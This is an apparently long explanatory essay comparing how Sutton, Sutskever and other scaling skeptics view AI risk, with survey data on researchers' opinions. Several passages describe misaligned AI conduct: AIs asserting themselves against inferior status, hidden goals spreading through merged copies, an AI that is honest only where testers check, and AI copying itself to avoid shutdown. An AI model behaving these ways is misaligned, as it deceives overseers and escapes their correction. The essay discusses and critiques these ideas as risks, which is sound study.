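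### AI as citizens

Sutton held most of these views before his Turing Award brought them to a wider audience. In 2023, he gave a talk called "AI Succession" and spoke about alignment at a University of Toronto conference. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton challenged the assumption that AI systems' goals should always mirror human goals. He thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He argued that people with different aims manage to live together, and that AI agents with their own aims could do the same. Since humans are never perfectly aligned with one another, he saw no need for perfect alignment between humans and AI.

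He did not want this freedom for every system, and thought a self-driving car, for example, should remain a tool. But he thought some advanced AIs might be more like citizens, and that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. He also thought it might not work, since AIs confined to an inferior status might eventually assert themselves as "successors." In the discussion, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. In his fourth premise, he expects the most intelligent beings to gain power, but he hopes they will not use it to dominate.

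### Decentralized cooperation and central control

By 2025, Sutton was presenting this hope as a political program. He contrasts centralized control with what he calls decentralized cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. Trade is an example, since a baker and a customer can want different things and both gain. Sutton told the Singapore audience that cooperation is "the source of all that is good in the world," although he had conceded in Edmonton a few weeks earlier that humans often "suck" at it.

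Sutton's examples of centralized control over people include restrictions on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions. For AI, he listed letters calling for a pause, limits on computing power, and efforts to align AIs "to people's goals," BetaKit reports. He therefore counts alignment, which most safety researchers regard as a technical problem, as an attempt at central control. He finds the arguments for controlling AI and for controlling people "eerily similar," and he thinks fear drives both. In Singapore, he warned that central authorities might take too much power and become authoritarian, or slow everything down with "sclerotic friction."

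These political views also make his forecast of succession more likely to come true, to the extent that people act on them. A world authority strong enough to halt AI research would make his first premise false, and he urges people to resist moves toward creating one.

Decentralized cooperation leaves open how a machine with its own goals would come to behave well. Sutton's answer, NUS News reports, is to change the machine's surroundings rather than the machine. People who grow up where cooperation is not rewarded will not cooperate, and he expects the same of AI. LeCun would protect people by fixing the machine's intrinsic cost, whereas Sutton would arrange the world so that the machine benefits from cooperating. "Welcome to the Era of Experience," a 2025 essay he wrote with David Silver, also directly discusses the safety of agents that learn from rewards. Sutton's fourth premise implies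 that machines will become much stronger than people. The incentives would have to keep working after that, when machines may gain little from cooperating with people.

Sutton has little patience with people who are more afraid of AI than he is. In March 2025, he told BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown," and that he disliked the term "AI safety." His greatest fear was that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he said in a speech in Shanghai that September that certain organizations and people stoke the fear of AI because they benefit from it. Like LeCun's suspicions about effective altruism, this might explain why some people are afraid, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. In the same speech, Sutton presented the four premises as the tenets of "realistic AI prognostication"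 and told his listeners to embrace AI "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure."

Sutton sees some dangers in how people use AI. He worries that users will believe whatever a chatbot tells them, though he blames gullibility rather than the technology. He would not work on military AI, and he told BetaKit that people shouldn't be eager to make "force-projecting AI."

His public statements in 2026 are consistent with these views. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he repeats that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people and that both should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety." In a keynote in Shanghai on July 17, he criticized excessive hype and fear and called for multilateral cooperation that benefits everyone, 金 reports. He also said that the age of superintelligence and augmented humans had not yet arrived.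 He thinks today's systems mostly pass on human knowledge and cannot discover things for themselves, so he can dismiss fears about them and still maintain his forecast.

Two days later, he told reporters that making frontier knowledge more transparent effectively lowers the risk that someone will misuse it. He did not explain how, but the idea fits his fear of concentrated power, since a secret method gives its owner an advantage that a published one does not. Openmind makes its research freely available so that "no country can dominate and control" it, as he had said in Singapore. He makes a limited exception for his company, Oak Lab, which needs income to pay for research. It will protect some core technology with patents for a short time, and he believes that no technical secret lasts forever. LeCun also defends openness, but he mainly wants companies to release trained models, while Sutton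 wants everyone to know how intelligence works. Neither kind of openness would stop a determined group from using what it learned to build something harmful.

### How a digital mind could lose itself

The most unusual danger Sutton describes is to the AIs themselves. In his conversation with Patel, he imagined an AI that has just acquired more computing power. The AI could use that power to think better. It could also create a copy of itself, send the copy to the other side of the planet to learn something new, and then take in what the copy had learned. With many copies, the central mind could keep growing more powerful.

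Suppose one copy of an AI has spent a year studying Indonesia. If the original read in everything the copy had learned, Sutton said, it would be adding many bits to its own thinking, and those bits "could have viruses in them, they could have hidden goals." They might change the original or take it over, and it would then have destroyed itself instead of gaining knowledge. Even without an attacker, the copy might have changed too much for the original to absorb it.

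People have some protection against this because they learn from one another slowly, through speech and writing, and can doubt what they hear. An AI that merges another mind's knowledge directly into its own mind would have to build its own defenses. Sutton considers this a cybersecurity question and expects it to become "a big concern," but he does not claim to know the answer.

The problem makes one route to superintelligence harder than it looks, because copies of an AI that pool everything they learn would also share any corruption. It might favor the decentralized world that Sutton prefers, in which separate minds exchange results without merging. But a hidden goal that took over a powerful AI would also endanger the people around it, and this could happen after the designers had finished their work, even if the original goals were good.

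## Sutskever: superintelligence is dangerous enough to need a company devoted to its safety

Sutskever has built a company around alignment, which Sutton counts among the attempts to control AI from the center. Both men expect superintelligent machines to be very powerful, but that power worries Sutskever, and he wants the first such machines to care about the beings they will have power over. His views are also the least settled of the three men's. He gave his fullest account of the danger to Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, where he proposed several remedies and expressed doubts about most of them.

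### From OpenAI to Safe Superintelligence

At OpenAI, Sutskever headed the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. The team no longer exists, according to SiliconANGLE. In November 2023, he and other board members tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and failed. Sutskever apologized and stayed until May 2024, according to GZERO Media. The researcher Jan Leike resigned shortly after him, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," as OODAloop reports.

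Accounts of the attempt to remove Altman differ. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes an ideological dispute in which Sutskever wanted to slow development for the public's safety and Altman wanted a profit-oriented company. 余's Chinese report *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026) attributes the attempt to lost trust in Altman's leadership. People lose trust in a boss for many reasons, so the episode is weak evidence of Sutskever's views on AI.

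In June 2024, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune, 2024). Their founding statement called building safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time" and promised "one goal and one product." They planned to work on safety and capabilities "in tandem," advancing capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. They also said their business model would insulate the work from "short-term commercial pressures."

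Keeping safety ahead of capabilities will be hard, because someone has to measure both and stop the work if the gap closes. The founders did not say how they would measure either one or who could order a halt.

Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant "safe like nuclear safety" and not "trust and safety," GZERO Media reports. Internet companies call their content moderation teams "trust and safety." These teams can miss some bad posts every day without causing a disaster, but reactor designers have to prevent even one catastrophic failure, and they do much of this through the plant's design. LeCun also wants safety built into the machine, but he compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made reliable over decades of testing. Nuclear safety also depends on government inspectors who can examine a plant and shut it down, and SSI's founders promised no comparable outside check.

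### Power and single-minded goals

Sutskever told Patel that "the whole problem is the power" while explaining why people find the danger hard to take seriously. He compared talking about future AI to talking about being old and frail. Young people can have the conversation, but then they go back to being young and healthy. He thinks most AI researchers have the same difficulty, because the systems they work with every day still make silly mistakes.

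Sutskever expects several superintelligent systems to appear at roughly the same time. He said one running on a continent-sized computer cluster could be very powerful. If it pursued even a sensible goal "in a very single-minded way," people "might not like the results." His example was care for sentient life, which is also the goal he recommends.

Sutskever did not describe the bad results, but a powerful system devoted to protecting every creature that can feel might, for example, shut down all livestock farming within a week or keep people indoors to reduce accidents. With little power, the same system could do little more than argue for such changes. Because the goal is the same in both cases, a designer who checked only the goal would miss the danger that comes from the system's power.

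LeCun finds it reassuring that a smarter planner would still have the objectives its engineers wrote. Sutskever's worry applies to that planner too, since it would pursue those objectives in ways its engineers had not thought of.

Sutskever suggested that the answer might be to avoid building "an RL agent in the usual sense," meaning one that uses reinforcement learning to pursue a reward. He called humans "semi-RL agents," because they pursue one reward until their emotions make them tire of it, then pursue another. He also mentioned government, whose designers set its three branches in permanent conflict with one another. Neither a person nor a divided government usually pursues one aim to the limit. He did not explain how to give a machine the same restraint. His suggestion conflicts with Sutton's program, in which reward drives everything the agent learns.

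### Alignment as a problem of generalization

Sutskever's main objection to language models is that they generalize badly, meaning they are bad at applying what they have learned from some cases to new ones. He suspects that the same weakness makes alignment difficult. He told Patel that an AI's ability to learn human values is "fragile," as is its ability to act on them, and asked whether both were "instances of unreliable generalization."

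Suppose developers want an AI to be honest. They cannot train it on every situation in which honesty matters, so they use a few thousand examples. The AI might learn to be honest, or it might learn to avoid the kinds of lies that testers catch. Both fit the examples equally well, and the difference appears only later, perhaps when the AI is keeping a company's accounts and nobody is checking. Even an AI that had learned to be honest could apply that value badly, for instance by announcing a patient's diagnosis in a crowded waiting room because a relative asked. A superintelligence would constantly meet unfamiliar situations, partly because its own actions would create them.

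People seem to learn from far fewer examples. Sutskever noted that a teenager learning to drive can tell right away how badly they are driving, without a teacher to score each turn. He attributes this to a value function, a term from reinforcement learning for a running estimate of how well things are going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows she has made a mistake long before she loses the game. Sutskever considers the human value function very robust, with a few exceptions involving addiction.

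Sutskever thinks emotions may be an important part of it. He had read about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

Sutskever is also puzzled by how evolution gave people such reliable social desires. Evolution could produce a taste for good food by connecting the brain's reward system to the sense of smell. But no sensor detects whether other people think well of someone. The brain has to work that out from a great deal of information, yet nearly everybody cares about it. Sutskever considered the idea that evolution had singled out a fixed location in the brain where this happens, but rejected it because people who lose half their brain in childhood still have all the usual regions in the remaining half.

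This puzzle matters for LeCun's plan to hard-wire submission and empathy, which are also high-level desires with no simple sensor to detect them. The human case suggests that such desires can be built in, but Sutskever knows of no good explanation of how evolution did it.

If Sutskever is right about generalization, a single discovery could make AI both more capable and easier to align. That would give concrete meaning to SSI's promise to work on capabilities and safety together, and explain why a scaling skeptic put safety in his company's name.

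However, an AI could understand human values in any situation and still not adopt them, just as a con artist generalizes very well about what other people want and fear without sharing their interests. Sutskever is talking about acting on values as well as learning them, but he did not show that better generalization would improve both. Better generalization would also make an AI with bad values more effective. Sutskever told Patel that questions about what much better generalization would do are "still unanswerable."

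Sutskever may also have less time than his theory requires. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher agrees that language models need an extraordinary amount of data and learn only superficially once training ends. The researcher used to expect these weaknesses to limit the danger but no longer does, because a model that learns inefficiently may still quickly get better at steering the world. If so, SSI could be right about the next kind of AI without doing anything about the risk from current models.

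Sutskever says he has "a lot of opinions" on how to achieve human-like generalization, but he would not discuss them with Patel. He explained that not all ideas in machine learning are discussed freely, "and this is one of them." As a result, other researchers cannot examine the method his hopes for alignment depend on.

### Remedies and his doubts about them

Sutskever thinks companies should aim for something better than self-improving AI, the one big idea he says everyone has been locked into. He proposes AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically." He believes this may be easier to build than AI that cares only about humans, because "the AI itself will be sentient."

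Sutskever thinks the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, because this is most efficient, and that empathy, including empathy for animals, emerges as a result. He argues that a sentient AI that understood other beings in the same way might also come to care about them. But he simply asserted that the AI would be sentient. He also conceded that some people might find human empathy for animals insufficient, which is a serious problem for the argument. Farmers may understand that pigs feel pain and still send them to slaughter, and humans would be hoping for better treatment than that from a superintelligence.

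Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, trillions and then quadrillions of them. If an AI cared equally about each sentient being, 8 billion people would receive less than 1% of its concern in a world with a trillion sentient AIs, and less than one part in 100,000 in a world with a quadrillion. Patel therefore doubted that care for sentient life was the right criterion for anyone who wanted humans to keep some control.

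Sutskever agreed that care for sentient life might not be "the best criterion," but he thought the idea had merit and wanted it on a short list that companies could consult when the time came. Later in the conversation, he made a more modest case for it, saying that if the first several very powerful systems cared for sentient life or loved humanity, things could go well "at least for quite some time." He also named care for people and being "democratic" as possible aims, alone or in combination. These aims could conflict, since an AI that cared for all sentient life might oppose a law that most voters wanted, while a democratic one would presumably carry it out.

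Sutskever thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, because this would address many of the other concerns, including Patel's. He said he was "not sure" how to do it.

A year later, Sam Altman, whom Sutskever had tried to remove from OpenAI, made a similar proposal. On November 30, 2026, Altman called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He would raise the limits as safety measures and human abilities improved. Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, want the laboratories to agree on the limits and require safeguards before each increase, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The same day, Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" and said Anthropic would delay training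 its next model by at least six weeks.

A limit on how fast AI advances gives more time for safety work but, unlike a permanent cap on power, still allows AI to reach any level of power eventually. Altman's proposal falls between the two because his limits can rise. Each kind of limit requires a way to measure what it restricts. A cap on power may be the hardest to enforce because a system's power depends partly on how much computing its owner gives it and what its owner lets it control.

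Sutskever also suggested making superintelligent systems narrow, so that one company's AI might be superb at litigation and another's at some complicated part of the economy. He expects the market to encourage this, because a company that has spent heavily on training its AI in one field will have an advantage there, and rivals will prefer other fields. Patel replied that the first company to build a human-like learner could put copies to work in every field. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" and did not rebut it, saying only that his "strong intuition" was that things would go differently.

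Several of Sutskever's remedies need companies to cooperate. He expects fierce competitors to work together on safety as AI becomes visibly more powerful and they grow more fearful of it, and he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken a small first step. He also expects all the companies to settle on much the same alignment strategy. A shared strategy would make an agreement easier to reach, but a company might still gain by breaking it.

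By July 2026, Sutskever was asking governments to help. In *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They warned that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. In a comment published with the statement, Sutskever wrote that society could manage the risks of "the coming intelligence explosion" only by building such tools before it needed them. He had sounded less certain in November 2025, when Patel asked whether he expected an intelligence explosion. He predicted rapid economic growth and doubted that many copies of himself would achieve much more than one, since research needs people who think differently.

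Sutskever's last remedy is for the long run. He can imagine a period when everyone has a high income, but he thinks it would end because political arrangements have a "shelf life." Each person might instead have an AI that earns money for them and argues for their interests in politics. The AI would send its owner a short report, and the owner would reply, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever calls this precarious because the owner no longer takes part in anything.

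Sutskever would solve the problem by having people become part AI, using a much more advanced version of Neuralink's brain implants. A person would then understand whatever the AI understood and be fully involved in each situation. "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution," he said. It solves less than he suggests, since a person can understand a decision completely and still have no power to change it. It would also create augmented humans, one of the two outcomes that Sutton calls succession.

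### From the straight shot to gradual release

SSI began with a plan to build superintelligence directly, without first selling weaker products. Its founders call this a "straight shot." Sutskever told Bloomberg in 2024 that the first product would be the safe superintelligence and that the company would "not do anything else up until then," GZERO Media reports.

The plan was meant to keep the company out of what he calls the rat race, in which competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. It also saves money. When Patel asked how SSI could tell good ideas from brittle ones without its rivals' computing power, Sutskever granted that other companies had raised much more. But he said they spend much of it on running models for customers, on sales staff and on product features, while SSI could put a larger share of its $3 billion into research. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was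 spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that big companies divide their computing power among many projects, and that new ideas often need little of it. AlexNet, for example, was trained on two graphics processors.

But by then he was less committed to the plan. Asked whether SSI still intended to take the straight shot, he said, "Maybe." One reason was that superintelligence might take a long time. The other was that over the previous year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance," because he thinks people cannot imagine powerful AI from a description. He said an essay about what AI will do is "interesting," but seeing an AI do it is "incomparable." He also expects governments and the public to want action once they have seen powerful AI.

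Sutskever said that even a straight shot to superintelligence would include a gradual release, so the open question was what to release first. The superintelligence he envisions would also keep learning on the job after release. This makes earlier safety tests less reliable, because a system working in a hospital two years later would be slightly different from the one that passed them. A gradual release would give people a chance to notice the change if they kept testing the system.

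Gradual release has drawbacks too. It would bring SSI back into the market its founders wanted to avoid, and it would inform competitors. Sutskever told Patel that when somebody releases a human-like learner, rivals will not know how it works, but will know that "something different is possible" and will try to work it out. A demonstration that he hopes will make the public more careful could therefore also start a race.

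SSI has not publicly dropped its original plan. In the July 2026 announcement of its partnership with Nvidia, the company still describes itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with one product (NVIDIA, 2026).

### The safety label and the evidence for it

*When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that SSI has released "no model, no product, no paper" in more than two years. Outsiders can judge the company only by its founding statement, some announcements and Sutskever's remarks, because they have no safety test to repeat or model to try to break.

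SSI has kept some distance from commercial pressure. Meta offered to buy the company in 2025, while it was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion, and Sutskever refused. Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever told Patel that Gross gained "a lot of near-term liquidity" and was the only person from SSI to go. Refusing the offer was costly but kept SSI independent. Even so, Globes reported in August 2026 that some of its investors were thought to be pressing for progress toward a product.

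Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026. FutureSearch puts the investment at $5 billion, which brings SSI's total funding to about $8 billion for a staff of roughly 50. According to Nvidia's announcement, SSI will have ten times as much computing power as before. Sutskever said the company now had "research that is worthy of scaling up." This is consistent with his skepticism about scaling, because he objects to scaling the current recipe and believes he has found a better one. But SSI, which has promised to keep safety ahead, can now increase its systems' capabilities much faster, and the announcement includes no safety standard or test.

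NVIDIA says it had "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research" before entering the partnership, and that the research direction would produce "robustly aligned" AI. SiliconANGLE reported that SSI had reached significant milestones, but NVIDIA named none in its announcement. A chip company can judge whether research is promising enough to justify a large computer, but it also has a commercial reason to judge it favorably. 余 points out that SSI had mainly used Google's chips, so the deal won NVIDIA an important customer from a competitor, though 余 also speculates that concern about safety played a part.

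In August 2026, Globes reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, expected the company to launch its first language model within days. Rumors described a model that could update its own parameters while reading a document. Some experts thought this would make it safer, while others doubted that SSI had built a safer model at all. No launch followed. In a later forecast, FutureSearch noted that more rumors in October also remained unconfirmed. It gave a 3% chance that SSI would show anything in 2026 and a 60% chance of some public release before 2029.

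When SSI launched, the analyst Mehta warned in Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* that the company might distract people from making today's AI safe, and doubted that its founders were clear about their milestones. Mehta also expected SSI to attract researchers frustrated with the changing strategies of other AI companies. Defenders can point to SSI's focus on safety. SiliconANGLE contrasts SSI with competitors that have lowered their safety standards, but SSI has no product and so has had fewer occasions to lower its own.

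SSI could let safety experts with no stake in the company examine its research in confidence, as it has already shown its research to Nvidia without publishing it. The best defense of SSI's secrecy is that publishing a method for building superintelligence would give it to less careful developers. That would justify keeping the method from the public, but not from independent experts who agreed to keep it confidential.

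## Other scaling skeptics, and what surveys show about doubt and worry

LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever are too few to show whether doubt about scaling leads people to a particular view of risk. Other scaling skeptics disagree even more widely than these three. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, while another calls superintelligence a fairy tale. Surveys cover several hundred less famous researchers, and two of the surveys asked the same people about both scaling and catastrophe.

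### Skeptics who worry and skeptics who don't

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of language models, and he wants governments to regulate AI strictly. In 2023, he sat beside Sam Altman at a US Senate hearing where both men urged politicians to consider regulation, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). In slides from about that time, Marcus described a good future with a global AI agency and thoughtful government regulation. He also described a bleak one in which the industry stays stuck on language models, and a few companies grow more powerful than states and use rules they wrote themselves to shut out competitors.

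In an interview that Taipei Times (2023) published that June, he said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now." He worried more that companies were building systems they could not control very well.

Marcus's doubts about language models add to this worry. In December 2025, he called them a "dress rehearsal" for general intelligence and said "you can't really align them," according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He expects general intelligence to take many more years because it needs world models, according to Zuckerman's *Govern or be governed* (2025), which reports on an October 2025 talk. LeCun would agree with most of this, but he resists restrictions on AI, while Marcus thinks a technology's unreliability is a reason for governments to regulate it. In May 2026, Marcus co-wrote a commentary, listed on Fortune's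 *Gary Marcus* page, about the lack of a good test for America's 1,200 AI bills.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, is far more frightened. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira gives Byrnes's P(doom), his estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, as 90%. Yet he expects language models to plateau before they become truly dangerous. He fears a successor that works more like a brain and learns by actor-critic reinforcement learning. LeCun's design also has an actor and a critic.

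*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes an old scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. The system has no intrinsic interest in whether humans live or die. Byrnes places himself much closer to this scenario than most safety researchers, many of whom think events have already disproved it. He still had a high P(doom) in a later conversation, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, although the interviewer had been struck by how friendly and cooperative a very capable coding model was. Such behavior in a language model offers little reassurance if the danger comes from a different kind of machine.

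Byrnes and LeCun both think that current AI is missing something important. LeCun finds this reassuring because he expects many laboratories to fill the gap gradually. Byrnes takes seriously the possibility that a small team will fill it, and thinks a plateau in language models could mean that the dangerous system arrives suddenly, after people have spent years learning to trust a safer one.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, disputes the sudden jump itself. In an August 2024 talk, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he attributed language models' apparent progress in their weak areas to superficial, brittle fixes. According to the talk's forum page, he left Google to found an AI startup. The Decoder reports that he now expects progress to come from systems that adapt to new problems on their own.

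Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In such an explosion, an AI would improve its own design, each version would be better at making further improvements, and its intelligence would grow exponentially. According to a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet thinks that our environment, not our brain, limits our intelligence, and that much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilization. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organization, published a rebuttal, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet later granted on the AI Podcast (*François Chollet*) that self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing," but said it typically does not explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

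For example, suppose a research project's time is half thinking and half laboratory experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the total time to 50.5% of the original, making the project only about twice as fast. This is a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion within days, at least until machines also speed up the experiments. It affects whether people will have time to correct failures, but not what goals a machine would have once it had slowly become smarter than they are.

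Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has disputed existential risk more directly. In a June 2023 public debate in Toronto, she and LeCun argued against Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI research does not pose an existential threat. In a 2019 newspaper essay, she criticized Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent machine that solves global warming by getting rid of humans, because she thought a machine with so little common sense about what people meant would not be superintelligent. Her argument works less well against the possibility of a machine that understands its instructions but pursues a different goal than against one that misunderstands them.

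The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in 2024 that scaling alone had virtually no chance of producing general intelligence. But their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" relies more on how societies adopt inventions. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganize the work around it. They expect AI to spread similarly slowly, with people and institutions remaining in control, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. Like LeCun, they oppose restricting AI to a few trusted companies because this would concentrate power. Their argument could hold even if AI became much more capable, provided that hospitals, courts and banks still adopted it slowly.

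The computer scientist Cal Newport has stronger doubts but still wants someone to intervene. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames harms on "reckless experiments" by companies pursuing superintelligence. He thinks their ideological commitments prevent them from reforming themselves. People who don't expect superintelligence have no reason to fear losing control to it, but they can still be alarmed by those trying to build it.

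### Doubt is common, and so is opposition to a pause

These examples show that doubt about scaling is compatible with almost any view of risk, but they don't show which combinations are common. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield general intelligence. The survey, which accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI 2025), had 475 respondents. Of these, 67% were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Because the question covered all current approaches, it did not count people as doubters if they expected language models to fail but another existing method to succeed. The result may therefore understate doubt about language models in particular.

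The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. But 82% wanted AGI to be under public control if private companies developed it, which suggests that many were still worried.

If the same people answered both questions, at least 46% of them both doubted scaling and opposed a pause (76 + 70 − 100). But the totals do not show whether doubt made people more opposed to a pause. The share of doubters who opposed it could have been anywhere from 61%, if everyone else opposed it too, to 92%, if nobody else did. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so fewer than 475 people may have answered the questions about general intelligence.

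### A large disagreement about risk without one about whether powerful AI will come

The Forecasting Research Institute examined worry in much more depth. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were not. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the unconcerned participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

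The participants spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, arguing and forecasting. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the unconcerned group's had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they stayed so far apart.

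Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, though they do not report asking whether scaling would work. The median probability was 90% in the unconcerned group and 88% in the concerned group. Both groups therefore thought very powerful AI was likely, but their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than 150.

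The two groups did disagree about when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines the future, which is close to what Sutton calls succession. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the unconcerned group 2450. Their median probabilities of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

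Estimates of such small probabilities can depend on how the question is asked. In another 2023 survey by the institute, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When the institute asked for odds of one in some number, the estimate was 750,000 times lower, or about one in 15 million, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …*, a critique of its question wording. Wording probably sways experienced forecasters less, but the gap between 20% and 0.12% may not be as exact as it looks.

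*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes adversarial collaboration and its limits. The more informative follow-up will come in 2030, when most of the forecasting questions will have answers. One of the most important questions is whether independent testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The unconcerned participants said that real demonstrations of such abilities would change their minds more than theoretical arguments would.

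### Asking the same people about both

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured both doubt and worry. The survey had 111 respondents with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of those invited. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined general intelligence, or AGI, as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning (ML) paradigms could produce it, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. The average ratings by profession were:

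| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

In the table, people who doubt current methods appear to worry less about risk, but safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample. All nine of their published averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were seven of them. People may also go into safety research because they expect current methods to lead to something dangerous, in which case the table partly reflects how people choose a profession.

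Group averages can hide the opposite pattern among individuals. Within each profession, the strongest doubters might be the most worried, as Byrnes is. The paper gives no correlation between individual answers to these two statements, but its diagram of the strongest correlations does not include the statement about existing paradigms. This weakly suggests that views on scaling matter less than views on whether AI will have its own drives or whether people can always turn it off.

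People can use the same doubt in very different ways. Asked an open question about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another said it was the belief that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

An older survey allows a better estimate of how doubt about scaling relates to worry about AI risk. In May and June 2022, before ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They analyzed answers from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Among those who took a side, 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically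 any important problem in the field. The respondents had guessed that 47% would agree. The survey also found that 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

Michael and colleagues listed the 20 strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, the weakest of which was 0.28. The list does not pair the scaling question with the catastrophe question, so the correlation between those two was at most about 0.28 in either direction. Even at that level, answers to one would account for only about 8% of the variation in answers to the other.

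The researchers also looked for opinions that tended to go together. In one set, which they called "deep learning pessimism," the belief that much current research was on the wrong track went with the view that catastrophe was plausible. This combination is closer to Marcus's views than to LeCun's. No set explained more than 12% of the variation, and the researchers warned against dividing the field into camps for and against scaling.

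This is the most direct evidence available, but it has two weaknesses. Solving problems in language processing is easier than achieving general intelligence, and researchers answered before seeing what ChatGPT and its successors could do. A survey today might find a stronger connection. Still, neither survey of the same people gives good reason to guess someone's view of risk from their view of scaling.

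### Whether the ventures explain the views

LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever each lead a company whose pitch fits his view of AI risk, so a cynic might say that each man holds his view because it helps him raise money.

The dates rule out the simplest version of this explanation. LeCun published his design in 2022, and Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the probability of doom below 1%. He left Meta to start AMI Labs about two years later. Sutton gave his talk on AI succession in 2023, three years before he founded Oak Lab. OpenAI announced in July 2023 that Sutskever would co-lead its new Superalignment team, almost a year before he started Safe Superintelligence.

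But LeCun and Sutskever already worked for technology companies when they made or acted on these judgments. LeCun had been at Meta for about a decade, and his calm about AI risk suited a company that wanted to release its models openly. The dates therefore rule out his new company as the cause of his opinions, but not Meta. Sutskever's employer is a less likely influence on his views, since he turned against its chief executive. Sutton's view that human extinction might be acceptable was unlikely to appeal to investors.

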